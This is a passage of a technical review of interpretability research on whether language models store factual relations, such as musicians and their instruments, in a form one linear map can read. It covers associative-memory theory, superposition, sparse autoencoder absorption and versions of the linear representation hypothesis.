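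| Map from common facts | Map from rare facts | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | One map is enough |
| Fails | Works | Common and rare facts need different maps |
| Fails | Fails | No linear map found for the rare facts |

The third result would be hard to interpret if the model couldn't recall the rare facts, so the test should include only those it can. But the remaining rare facts may be the ones it can predict from the subject's name. The common and rare groups should therefore have similar objects, and the test should include a probe on the starting embeddings. For facts on which both maps fail, a non-linear probe could show whether the subject's state contains the answer.

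Nobody seems to have published such a test. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Wikidata facts, but only on those the models knew reasonably well, which probably excludes many rare ones. Merullo and colleagues already have most of what is needed for the test, since they counted how often each pair appeared in OLMo's training data before averaging.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) provide tools for better counts of how often a model saw a subject together with its object. They marked mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, so a search for the Buffalo Bills also finds "the team" where it refers to them, but doesn't return mentions of the city of Buffalo. They then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on this text and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. Researchers can look up which training steps included text mentioning both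 the subject and the object.

Gottesman and colleagues used the tools to study recall. They did not fit linear maps, leaving that to future work on how representations form. Co-occurrence predicted correct answers better than the popularity of the subject or object. Still, the billion-parameter model learned some facts it had seen ten times or fewer between checkpoints, and forgot others it had seen more than a thousand times. It also did better on very frequent facts when the text used full names instead of pronouns or descriptions. Two facts with the same count may therefore have given the model different amounts of usable evidence.

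These models may know too few rare facts for the test. The billion-parameter models answered about 66% of questions correctly when subject and answer often occurred together, but only 7.4% of all questions in a set dominated by rare facts. Because the models are small, however, researchers could run a different experiment: retrain one after deleting or repeating mentions of selected facts, then check whether the same map still works for those subjects. This would provide the causal evidence that Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to collect.

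## Why would a model store a relation so that one map can read it?

A language model could use its weights as a lookup table to memorize every country's capital, even if the countries' vectors were unrelated to the capitals' vectors. Alternatively, each country's vector could be a sum of the facts about that country, and a small network could pick out the fact that fits the prompt. Theorists have shown that transformers can do both. Only the second arrangement explains why a map fitted to some countries should also work for others.

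### A lookup table made of vectors

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, gave every subject x a random vector e_x of length 1 and every object a random output vector of length 1. The facts of one relation go into a single matrix,

W = Σ u(x) e_xᵀ

where u(x) is the output vector of x's object and the sum runs over all subjects. Multiplying W by the vector for France gives

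W e_France = u(France) + Σ (e_x · e_France) u(x)

Here u(France) is the output vector for Paris, and the sum runs over the other countries. Those countries contribute little, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, e_x · e_France is typically about 1/64. Even with 100,000 subjects, the scores of wrong objects would vary by only about 0.08 around zero, while the right object would score about 1.

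Nichani and colleagues proved that such a matrix can store roughly d² facts in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, if no two subjects share an object. A linear map can match arbitrary target vectors exactly for only d + 1 subjects, but here the right object only has to score highest. A linear map can therefore pick the right object for every stored subject even if the subjects' vectors contain no information about the objects.

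However, the matrix is useless for a subject not in the table. The new vector is nearly perpendicular to all the stored ones, so every object scores close to zero. If a model stored its facts this way, a regression fitted to some subjects would do no better than guessing on the rest.

An LRE might still succeed, because the derivative of W e is W, which contains all the facts. But this works only if the table is linear, and transformers can also store facts in an MLP. For a suitable whole number k, the MLP in the proof approximates

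F(e) = Σ (e_x · e)ᵏ u(x)

With k = 3, an overlap of 1/64 shrinks to about 1/262,000, so the table has room for many more facts. Its Jacobian at France is

J = k Σ (e_x · e_France)ᵏ⁻¹ u(x) e_xᵀ

In this sum, the fact about France has weight k. For k = 3, the weight of any other fact is typically about 4,000 times smaller. An LRE averaged over eight countries would contain little except the capitals of those eight. A model could therefore give the correct answer for every subject of a relation and still have an LRE that fails on every subject outside the average.

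To handle several relations, Nichani and colleagues used a one-layer transformer that adds the subject's vector to the relation's and looks up the sum. It can store every fact if either its attention part or its MLP has about as many parameters as there are facts, again apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can store random facts with far fewer parameters.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why real language models forget old facts when they learn new ones. If old and new facts go into the same lookup table, a new fact disturbs the old ones it overlaps with. The experiments found that overlap does govern forgetting, but the lookup table is a premise of the explanation, so this is only indirect evidence that models have one.

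### Two facts in one vector

A vector can hold several facts as a sum of directions, one for each fact. When these directions overlap, reading one fact also picks up part of the others, which researchers call interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each fact accurately enough.

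Suppose "plays the trumpet" has the direction (1, 0) and "born in Illinois" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Miles Davis has both properties, so his vector is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the trumpet direction is 1.6, of which 1 comes from the trumpet and 0.6 is interference from his birthplace. Someone from Illinois who does not play the trumpet still scores 0.6.

Reading with (1, −0.75) instead fixes the problem. This vector gives 1 for Miles Davis and 0 for the other person, because it is perpendicular to the birthplace direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the best vector for reading a property can differ from the vector that stores it.

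With three properties in two dimensions, no such correction exists, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to two different directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one property is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero, the same as if none were present.

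The number of dimensions superposition needs therefore depends on how many facts a vector holds at once. If each vector holds at most k of m possible facts, a non-linear decoder can recover them from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that recovering them all with a fixed linear map takes a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². Ten times as many facts per vector would take nearly a hundred times as many dimensions. A hidden state can thus be a plain sum of facts and still have too few dimensions for a linear map to read them accurately.

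*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites evidence of strong superposition in four families of language models, where the squared overlap between vectors is inversely proportional to the model's width. Random vectors would show the same trend, so we can't tell from it whether subjects' vectors contain their facts.

### A theorem about facts inside the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a way to keep the facts apart. For N subjects and R relations, they prove that a one-layer transformer can store all N × R facts with

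d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this is 1,153 dimensions for 65,536 facts. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions.

In the construction, each object has a code made of 6 log₂ N numbers, each +1 or −1. For 4,096 objects, each code has 72 numbers. The dot product of a code with itself is 72, and the codes can be chosen so that no two different ones have a dot product above 54, so the right object always scores highest. A subject's vector is a stack of codes, one for its object in each relation, followed by a zero. The vector for relation j is all zeros except for its last entry, which is j.

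The attention layer adds the two vectors. For each block v_ℓ of the stack, the MLP then computes

[v_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|]₊ − [−v_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|]₊

where the subtraction applies to every number in the block and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If ℓ equals j, nothing is subtracted and the result is v_ℓ. For any other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from numbers no larger than 1, so both terms vanish. Adding up the results leaves only the code for the right object.

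For example, with two relations and codes shortened to two numbers, trumpet could be (1, −1) and Miles Davis's birthplace, Alton, could be (−1, −1). If instrument is relation 1, adding the relation's vector to his gives (1, −1, −1, −1, 1). The MLP copies the first block and turns the second into zeros, which gives (1, −1), the code for trumpet.

For a fixed relation, the network copies the same block for every subject and discards the others. This is a linear map, so its Jacobian is the same at every subject. An LRE computed from a single musician would therefore be exact for every musician.

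A linear function cannot switch between relations. If it takes the subject's vector s and the relation's vector r, it has the form A s + C r + b, so its outputs for two subjects differ by A(s₁ − s₂), whatever the relation. But two trumpeters from different towns should have the same output for "plays the instrument" and different outputs for "was born in". The network therefore needs a non-linear step, which either an MLP or attention can provide. A second version of the construction has no MLP and uses an attention head for each relation to copy that relation's block.

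The formula makes the storage requirement look smaller than it is, because the facts are now in the table of subject vectors, which has 4,096 rows of 1,153 numbers in this example. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup table. The reduction is in the size of the MLP, whose width grows with R log N rather than with the number of facts.

An even simpler arrangement works if every combination of subject and relation has its own object. The object's vector can then be a code for the subject followed by a code for the relation. Adding the two input vectors produces this vector, so each relation is a fixed offset. Rohweder and colleagues found a less extreme form of this in the relations for capitals and largest cities, which partly shared a matrix and differed in their anchors. Like any fixed offset, this arrangement fails when subjects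 share an object.

The theory also suggests that a relation may have no linear map from the original subject if the model works it out in steps. To find the mother of somebody's wife in a single pass, a selector of this kind needs a block for every pair of relations, which means R² blocks instead of R. Otherwise, the model has to look up the wife first and then her mother. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, transformers did much worse on such chains as the number of steps and relations grew, unless they could write down the intermediate answers.

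### What small transformers learn

To see whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts. Each relation matched 4,096 subjects one-to-one with 4,096 objects. They varied the number of relations from 2 to 16 and the number of dimensions from 32 to 768. They let the subjects' vectors change during training in half of the experiments, and in the other half kept them fixed at their random starting values, as in the lookup theory.

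With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of up to 16 relations. This is a ninth of what the theorem requires, so the trained networks store their facts in fewer dimensions than the construction does. With fixed vectors, 16 relations took at least 512 dimensions.

The gap widens with more subjects. In tests with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the smallest number of dimensions that gave 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were learned. When the vectors were fixed, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP stayed small, and with the square root of that number if the MLP grew too.

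They then fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's vector to its object's. Given enough dimensions, the maps were almost perfect on subjects left out of the fit, but with fixed vectors they were no better than chance. Since the facts were random, names and common answers could not have helped. Every object also appeared only once per relation, so a map had to produce objects that were not in its fitting data. A single map can therefore read even a relation with thousands of possible answers, each belonging to one subject.

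The researchers also used the inverted maps for editing, much as Hernandez and colleagues did. They changed a subject's object for one relation, then checked whether the transformer gave the new answer and whether its answers for the other relations stayed the same. Networks with enough dimensions largely passed both tests. The scores are somewhat favourable because the researchers report the best result over different numbers of directions kept in the inverse.

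In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and left the trained attention and MLP weights unchanged. Instead of training new subject vectors, they calculated for each subject the shortest vector from which the existing linear maps would read its new objects. The transformers answered many questions about the new facts correctly. A lookup table in the MLP would have contained only the old facts and scored at chance, so the MLP had evidently learned to select a fact from whatever vector it received. When the researchers tried this on networks trained with fixed vectors, accuracy was near chance.

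### Right subject, wrong relation

If facts share too few dimensions, the selector should let some wrong facts through. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training networks that were too small for 16 relations and classifying their errors. With 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers for the right subject but the wrong relation, as if the model had named Miles Davis's birthplace instead of his instrument. If the errors were random, only 0.37% would be of this kind.

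| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that answer another relation | Median rank of the right object when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

With 48 dimensions, the networks gave 36% of the probability to the right object and 34% to the same subject's other objects. Their outputs were mixtures of stored facts, as we would expect if the facts interfered with each other.

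Networks with fixed vectors made the same kind of error, though less often. A lookup table that adds the subject's vector to the relation's can be expected to make such errors, because two questions about the same subject then have similar inputs. A high rate of these errors suggests that the facts are in the subject's vector, but some would occur even if they were not.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations in language models, such as confusing one capital with another, may have a similar cause. The comparison is loose, because a model that names the wrong capital has the right relation but the wrong country, and only about 3% of the errors in these networks were answers belonging to a similar subject. All 16 relations also had the same possible objects, so an object gave no clue to its relation. In real text, a town is never the answer to a question about instruments,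 which should make it easier to select the right relation.

### Looking up first, selecting later

A pretrained language model cannot keep all its facts in its token embeddings, because most names consist of several tokens. The embedding table has entries for "Miles" and "Davis" but none for the trumpeter Miles Davis. Some part of the network must act as a lookup table that recognizes the combination and retrieves facts about the person. Once those facts are in the hidden state at the end of the name, later layers only need to select one.

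Both accounts could therefore be true of the same model at different layers. This would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that enrichment comes mainly from early MLP layers. It would also explain why Hernandez and colleagues' maps generally worked better on enriched states than on starting embeddings, and why Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear probes improve through the middle layers of pretrained models. A relation would have a single map only at layers where the subject's state already contains the relation's facts. If the model retrieves a CEO's name only after processing the word "CEO", there may be no such layer for the relation between company and CEO.

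Results from a small language model suggest that a transformer layer can also make relations harder to read with a linear map. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 7.3 million parameters on sentences about real people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages, until it recalled 99.4% of the answers. Linear maps found the right object for 71% of held-out subjects from the starting embeddings, but for only 52% after the transformer layer. The researchers explain the drop by saying that the layer has to predict the next word at the subject's position, which disturbs the stored facts. When each name was a single token, the maps were right for over 97% of subjects.

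The causal tests of the theory have so far used only small transformers trained on random facts. Nobody appears to have tried the experiment with new facts and unchanged weights on a pretrained model, which would require first choosing the layer at which to replace the subjects' states. Real facts also differ from random ones. A person's birthplace helps predict their native language, for instance, and some facts are far more frequent than others. A separate code for each fact might not be the best way to store related facts.

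It is also unclear why training would favour this form of storage. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained several kinds of network to memorize the connections in graphs. The learned vectors reflected the overall structure of the graph, although a lookup table over arbitrary vectors would have been enough. The researchers conclude that no obvious pressure from the architecture, the optimization or the training task accounts for this. The theorem shows that facts fit into few dimensions when they are part of the subject's vector, but training isn't necessarily likely to find a solution just because it is efficient.

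### One concept, several learned directions

Researchers face the same one-or-many question when they look for single concepts, such as "starts with the letter S". They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's hidden states without labels. It learns a long list of directions, called latents, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many latents at once.

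When the list of latents is longer, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma-2-2B for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation latent can split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

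Splitting is harmless if the narrow latents together cover the broad concept. Chanin and colleagues identified a more troublesome version, called absorption. Let a be the model's direction for "starts with S" and c its direction for the word "short". The hidden state for "short" contains a + c, while the states for other words starting with S contain a without c. An autoencoder with latents a and c must activate both for "short". A second autoencoder, with latents a and a + c, must activate only a + c. Both reconstruct the states perfectly, but the second autoencoder has a lower penalty, and its "starts with S" latent is off for "short".

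They found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not to "short". Latent 1085 is active for that word instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off had no significant effect.

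The gap is in the autoencoder, not the model, because linear probes correctly classify words that the latents miss. None of the Gemma autoencoders tested matched the probes at identifying first letters. Separate latents for car makers and software firms would therefore not show that a model needs separate maps for their products. The model could still use one direction or map for both groups, even if the penalty split them into separate latents.

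Absorption happens because one concept implies another. In a test with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the first absorbed the second, more general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which is that training settles on features that can switch off without restricting the values of the others. "Starts with S" does not meet this condition because it cannot switch off while "short" is on.

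### Does any size give the right units?

Researchers cannot fix autoencoders by searching for the right number of latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it became more common with more latents and stronger sparsity. Using fewer latents does not solve the problem either, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

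One study compared GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

Larger autoencoders had a different fault: many of their latents stood for combinations of features. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, but a blue square then activates two of them. If it has a latent for each of the nine combinations, a blue square can activate just one. The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of one with 49,152 latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included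 science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E.

This decomposition is incomplete, as the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. To check whether the parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. They leave open whether a unique set of basic units exists, but conclude that larger autoencoders are unlikely to find one.

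With synthetic data, researchers know the true features in advance. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 trained autoencoders recovered all the features, although they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. These 200 covered only 10 of the 165 planned settings under the main training procedure, but they still show that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features.

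An autoencoder latent can have a plausible description even if its direction was never trained. Shi and colleagues report a comparison in which researchers scored autoencoders by how well a language model could predict when a latent is active from a description of it. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and those with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87.

Some of the studies that Shi and colleagues review found that subspaces were more stable than single directions. Different training runs of an autoencoder can divide the same subspace into different latents. A linear map can read from the whole subspace however the autoencoder divides it, so we can't determine how many maps a relation needs by counting latents.

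## What do these results say about the linear representation hypothesis?

In GPT-J, the LRE for company CEOs matches the model's answer for only 6% of companies. Whether this counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Some versions concern directions inside a hidden state, and only one concerns a map from subjects to objects.

### Four claims with one name

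In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that researchers have used "linear representation" to mean at least three things. It can mean that word pairs differing in one concept differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. Researchers studying superposition treat whole states as sums of concept vectors, and those studying LREs treat relations as linear maps. The table shows what four of these claims mean for musicians and their instruments.

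| Claim | Meaning for instruments | Does a failed LRE refute it? | Would it be false if no linear map worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | A flat boundary divides trumpeters' states from those of all other musicians, and likewise for every instrument | No | Yes, for at least one instrument |
| Constant shift | Changing only the instrument, from trumpet to guitar, moves every musician's state in the same direction | No | Not necessarily |
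| Sum of vectors | A musician's state is the sum of a vector for the instrument, one for the birthplace and so on | No | Not necessarily |
| Linear map | One W and one b give every musician's instrument | No, because another map may work | Yes |

A failed LRE shows only that an average of a few Jacobians does not reproduce the model's answers. Valer and colleagues' probe for tense worked in Llama-3.1-8B even though the LRE failed.

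If no linear map can pick the right instrument, the separation claim is also false. If the claim were true, each instrument would have a flat boundary, with positive scores on its players' side and negative scores on the other. A single map W s + b could produce all these scores, and the instrument with the highest score would always be the right one.

The constant-shift and sum claims can be true even if every linear map fails. Suppose a musician's state is a single number, and playing the guitar adds 1 to it and being born in London adds 2.

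| | Born in Illinois | Born in London |
|---|---|---|
| Trumpeter | 0 | 2 |
| Guitarist | 1 | 3 |

Every attribute is a direction in this example, and each state s is the sum of a birthplace term and an instrument term. Changing the instrument from trumpet to guitar adds 1, wherever the person was born. But no single linear map gives the instrument, because trumpeters are at 0 and 2, guitarists are at 1 and 3, and no cut-off separates the two groups. Two maps are enough, s − 0.5 for people from Illinois and s − 2.5 for people from London. Both are negative for trumpeters and positive for guitarists. Adding 1 still turns any trumpeter into a guitarist, so a relation can have good edits and no single map even when every attribute is a direction.

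A second coordinate for the birthplace would solve the problem in this example. Language models have thousands of coordinates, but they also store many facts. Garg and colleagues proved that reading facts with a linear map can take far more dimensions than storing them. The map for CEOs may also have failed because the model retrieves the CEO's name later, so the name isn't in the company's state. The company's industry and country could still be directions in that state, and the failed map would be no evidence either way.

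### What follows from a constant shift

Park and colleagues made the constant-shift claim precise for the last step of a language model. Suppose that the output vectors of "queen" and "king", of "woman" and "man", and of all similar pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector v. Then, for a text with the final state λ,

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α λ · v

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same v therefore works as a probe for gender with every pair. Park and colleagues also define a matching direction for the final state. They proved that adding it makes the female word more likely relative to the male one, without affecting the choice between English and French, which can vary independently of gender.

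We can infer little about LREs from these theorems, because an LRE starts from the subject's state at an intermediate layer. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory applies only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They call this mismatch an open problem.

The definition also requires a concept to have two contrasting values, such as male and female, but "trumpet" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the definition to features such as "is an animal", which they represent as vectors. They estimated vectors for more than 900 hierarchically related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

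### A claim that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear probes or sparse autoencoders without testing it. Their survey adopts Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all features that a network uses are directions, so one counterexample refutes it. In the weak version, only some are, so finding a feature that is not a direction cannot refute it.

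Even the strong version is hard to test with a failed map, because the failure would count against it only if the object of the relation were a feature that the network uses at the tested layer. The survey lists company and CEO as a case where researchers found no representation, and it lists features with a known non-linear form separately.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims about one feature y at a time, each for a stated model, place in the model and distribution of inputs. With a chosen measure of error and a tolerance ε, the feature is linear there if some W and b satisfy

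average error of W s + b as a prediction of y ≤ ε

For the instruments that GPT-J names, the LRE has an average error of 0.41 if every mismatch counts as an error of 1. This is evidence for linearity at a tolerance of 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.1 the LRE fails, but the linearity claim could still be true, because the definition allows any W and b, not only the LRE's.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. GPT-J gave the correct instrument for only 40 musicians, far fewer than the number of dimensions in its states, so a linear map could fit those 40 almost regardless of the answers. The input distribution therefore has to include musicians who were not used to find the map.

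Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being linear in a state and later layers using that feature, so high faithfulness and high causality are evidence for different claims.

Under this definition, changing the feature produces a new claim and doesn't make the failed one true. Linear probes for Othello-GPT's board failed for the colour of the discs and succeeded for "mine or yours". The second result makes the claim about ownership true but leaves the claim about colour false.

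### Which results depend on the coordinates?

If a network multiplied the first coordinate of a hidden state by ten and later layers divided it by ten, its outputs would stay the same. An edit that adds (1, 1) to the old state would have to add (10, 1) to the new one. A probe with weights (1, 1) would need weights (0.1, 1) to give the same score. The edit and the probe had the same direction before the change, but their cosine similarity afterward would be only 0.20.

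Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from such cases that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. The group in the title is the set of those changes. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify this set, the kind of object they are studying, how they obtain that object and what they claim about it.

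Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the rank of a matrix and whether one subspace contains another. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarities, but stretching a single coordinate does not. Scaling also changes lengths. Some studies mix claims that depend on different properties. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment on how models refuse requests, in which the same vector was both added to the states, where its length matters, and used as a direction to remove, where its length does not matter.

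The linear-map claim holds up well under this analysis. If we recode the subject's state as s′ = A s + t and the output state as o′ = B o + u, with A and B invertible, then o = W s + b becomes

o′ = B W A⁻¹ s′ + (B b + u − B W A⁻¹ t)

which is again one matrix and one constant. Whether a relation needs one map or several is therefore the same in all such coordinates, and so is the rank of W. This is not true of the overlap that Sakata and colleagues measured between the input directions of different domains. It is also not true of edits that keep only the strongest directions of W, because stretching a coordinate changes which directions are strongest.

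Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, since it has only one set of parameters. But they reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the angles are similar across training runs. They also argue that researchers cannot just declare the coordinates fixed. Multiplying all the query vectors in an attention head by an invertible matrix, and all the key vectors by that matrix's inverse transpose, leaves ordinary attention unchanged, so angles between keys cannot be a property of what the model computes.

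Park and colleagues faced the same problem with output vectors, since training does not determine the angles between them. They therefore chose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular:

⟨v, v′⟩ = vᵀ C⁻¹ v′

Here v and v′ are the directions of two concepts, and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The measured concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges this evidence because the same pattern appears almost everywhere. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. This dispute doesn't affect whether a relation has a linear map, because defining one doesn't require a measure of angle.

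### Do models with the same outputs share their linear maps?

Marconato and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every text and one has a linear map for a relation on its final states, the other does too. Otherwise, two such models could differ by a non-linear recoding of their states that changes the number of maps a relation needs, and a linear map could be an accident of how one model encodes its states.

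The simplest case is two models with the same number of dimensions, where each model's final states span the whole space, and so do the differences between its output vectors. If the models always give the same probabilities, there must be an invertible matrix M such that f(x) = M f̃(x) for every text x, where f(x) and f̃(x) are the final states of the first and second model.

Suppose that the first model has a linear map for "plays the":

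f("Miles Davis plays the") = A f("Miles Davis") + a

and that this holds for any text in place of "Miles Davis". Replacing f with M f̃ and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

f̃("Miles Davis plays the") = M⁻¹ A M f̃("Miles Davis") + M⁻¹ a

so the second model has a linear map too, with a different matrix. The argument works equally well in reverse, which means that either both models have such a map or neither does.

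In the general case, some directions in the states may have no effect on any probability, for instance when every output vector has a zero in the same coordinate. Another model with the same outputs can distort the states in those directions without limit. The full theorem therefore requires that the directions the matrix uses and the directions that distinguish the answers lie in the part of the space that affects probabilities. Parallel differences between vectors also carry over to the other model only within that part. Large distortions would hide parallel differences in simple plots, yet researchers see them in such plots of many models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or training procedure may restrict models more than their outputs do.

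The theorem assumes models with exactly the same probabilities and vocabulary, and a map that is exactly right for every possible text. Real models and LREs meet none of these conditions exactly. More seriously, this theorem, like those of Park and colleagues, covers only final states.

Two networks can give the same outputs but differ in what a linear map can read from an intermediate layer. Suppose one network stores two numbers x and y, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A second network could store x and xy instead, and recover y when needed by multiplying them, because x · xy = y. Both networks could give the same outputs, but a linear map can read the answer only from the second.

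An intermediate linear map is thus part of how a particular network works, and we cannot tell from the network's outputs whether the map exists. But Hernandez and colleagues found similar rankings of relations in three models with different sizes and training data, and in OLMo-3 linear maps still work far better for capitals than for CEOs. This agreement suggests that linearity does not depend on arbitrary details of each network. The most direct test would be to train several copies of one model from different random starting points and compare their maps.

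### Does splitting a relation make the hypothesis empty?

When a single linear map fails for a relation, a defender of linearity can keep dividing the subjects into smaller groups until each group has a linear map that fits. This always succeeds because the groups can shrink to single subjects. A hypothesis that allows unlimited splitting is therefore compatible with any result.

An additional map is justified only if it improves accuracy on subjects not used for fitting. One map per musician would be perfectly accurate for the original musicians, but there would be no map for a new one. Two maps, one for people from Illinois and one for people from London, raise accuracy from three cases in four to all four, and they work for any new musician from either place. If the same pattern continued over 50 birthplaces, a single cut-off would be right just over half the time. Fifty maps would always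 be right for people from those places, but they wouldn't cover someone from a fifty-first.

A test of linearity also has to take into account the rule that assigns subjects to groups. If a powerful non-linear classifier first sorts musicians by instrument, it has already found the answer before any linear map is applied. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the results, using a simple rule that does not depend on the answer. In Lee and colleagues' terms, splitting changes the distribution of inputs, so each group may have a linear map even though the claim about the whole relation is still false.

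Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, applied tests of this kind to 46 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They asked, for instance, whether going from two to three shifts the vector in the same direction for pictures of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. For each kind of picture, they matched vectors for "two" one-to-one with similar vectors for "three" and averaged the differences. They measured the cosine similarity between this average and a difference left out of it. They repeated the measurement with differences from the other kinds of picture and compared all the results with those for randomly drawn pairs.

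Across ten concepts, 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture did better than random pairs, but only 52.2% of tests between kinds did. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. In one encoder trained on labelled images, similarities for "two to three" were 0.45 to 0.59 within each kind of picture, but 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds were no better than chance. In CLIP, which learns from images with captions, all 12 were better than chance, although the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29. Success between kinds also depended on the concept, with 99.3% of tests succeeding for "dog to horse" and 18.3% for "dry to wet".

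The 99.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly any encoder will pass if its mean vectors for "two" and "three" differ. The matching is one-to-one, so the average difference is just the mean for "three" minus the mean for "two". The tests between kinds of picture are harder, and many encoders failed them, so the claim of a shared direction is clearly not trivial. But a failed test doesn't prove that there is no shared direction, especially for the seven concepts with only 30 images per value in each kind of picture.

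The closest comparison for relations in language models is Yuetian Lu and colleagues' test with products and their makers. By this standard, using one map for cars and another for software and technology was hardly worthwhile.

### Circles

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, so the feature does not split into two independent directions.

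Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were tested on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" to see whether they use the circle. Mistral solved 31 and Llama solved 29. In the early layers, changing the position on the circle and setting the rest of the state to its average affected the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state.

After a debate about whether this refutes the linear representation hypothesis, Engels and colleagues clarified that the features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but they are not one-dimensional. A linear map can also work on a circle. For example, "two days after" can be a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees, which one matrix performs for all seven days. Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits worked in the same way. However, models don't necessarily calculate like this. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues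 reported in 2026 that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such problems.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects.

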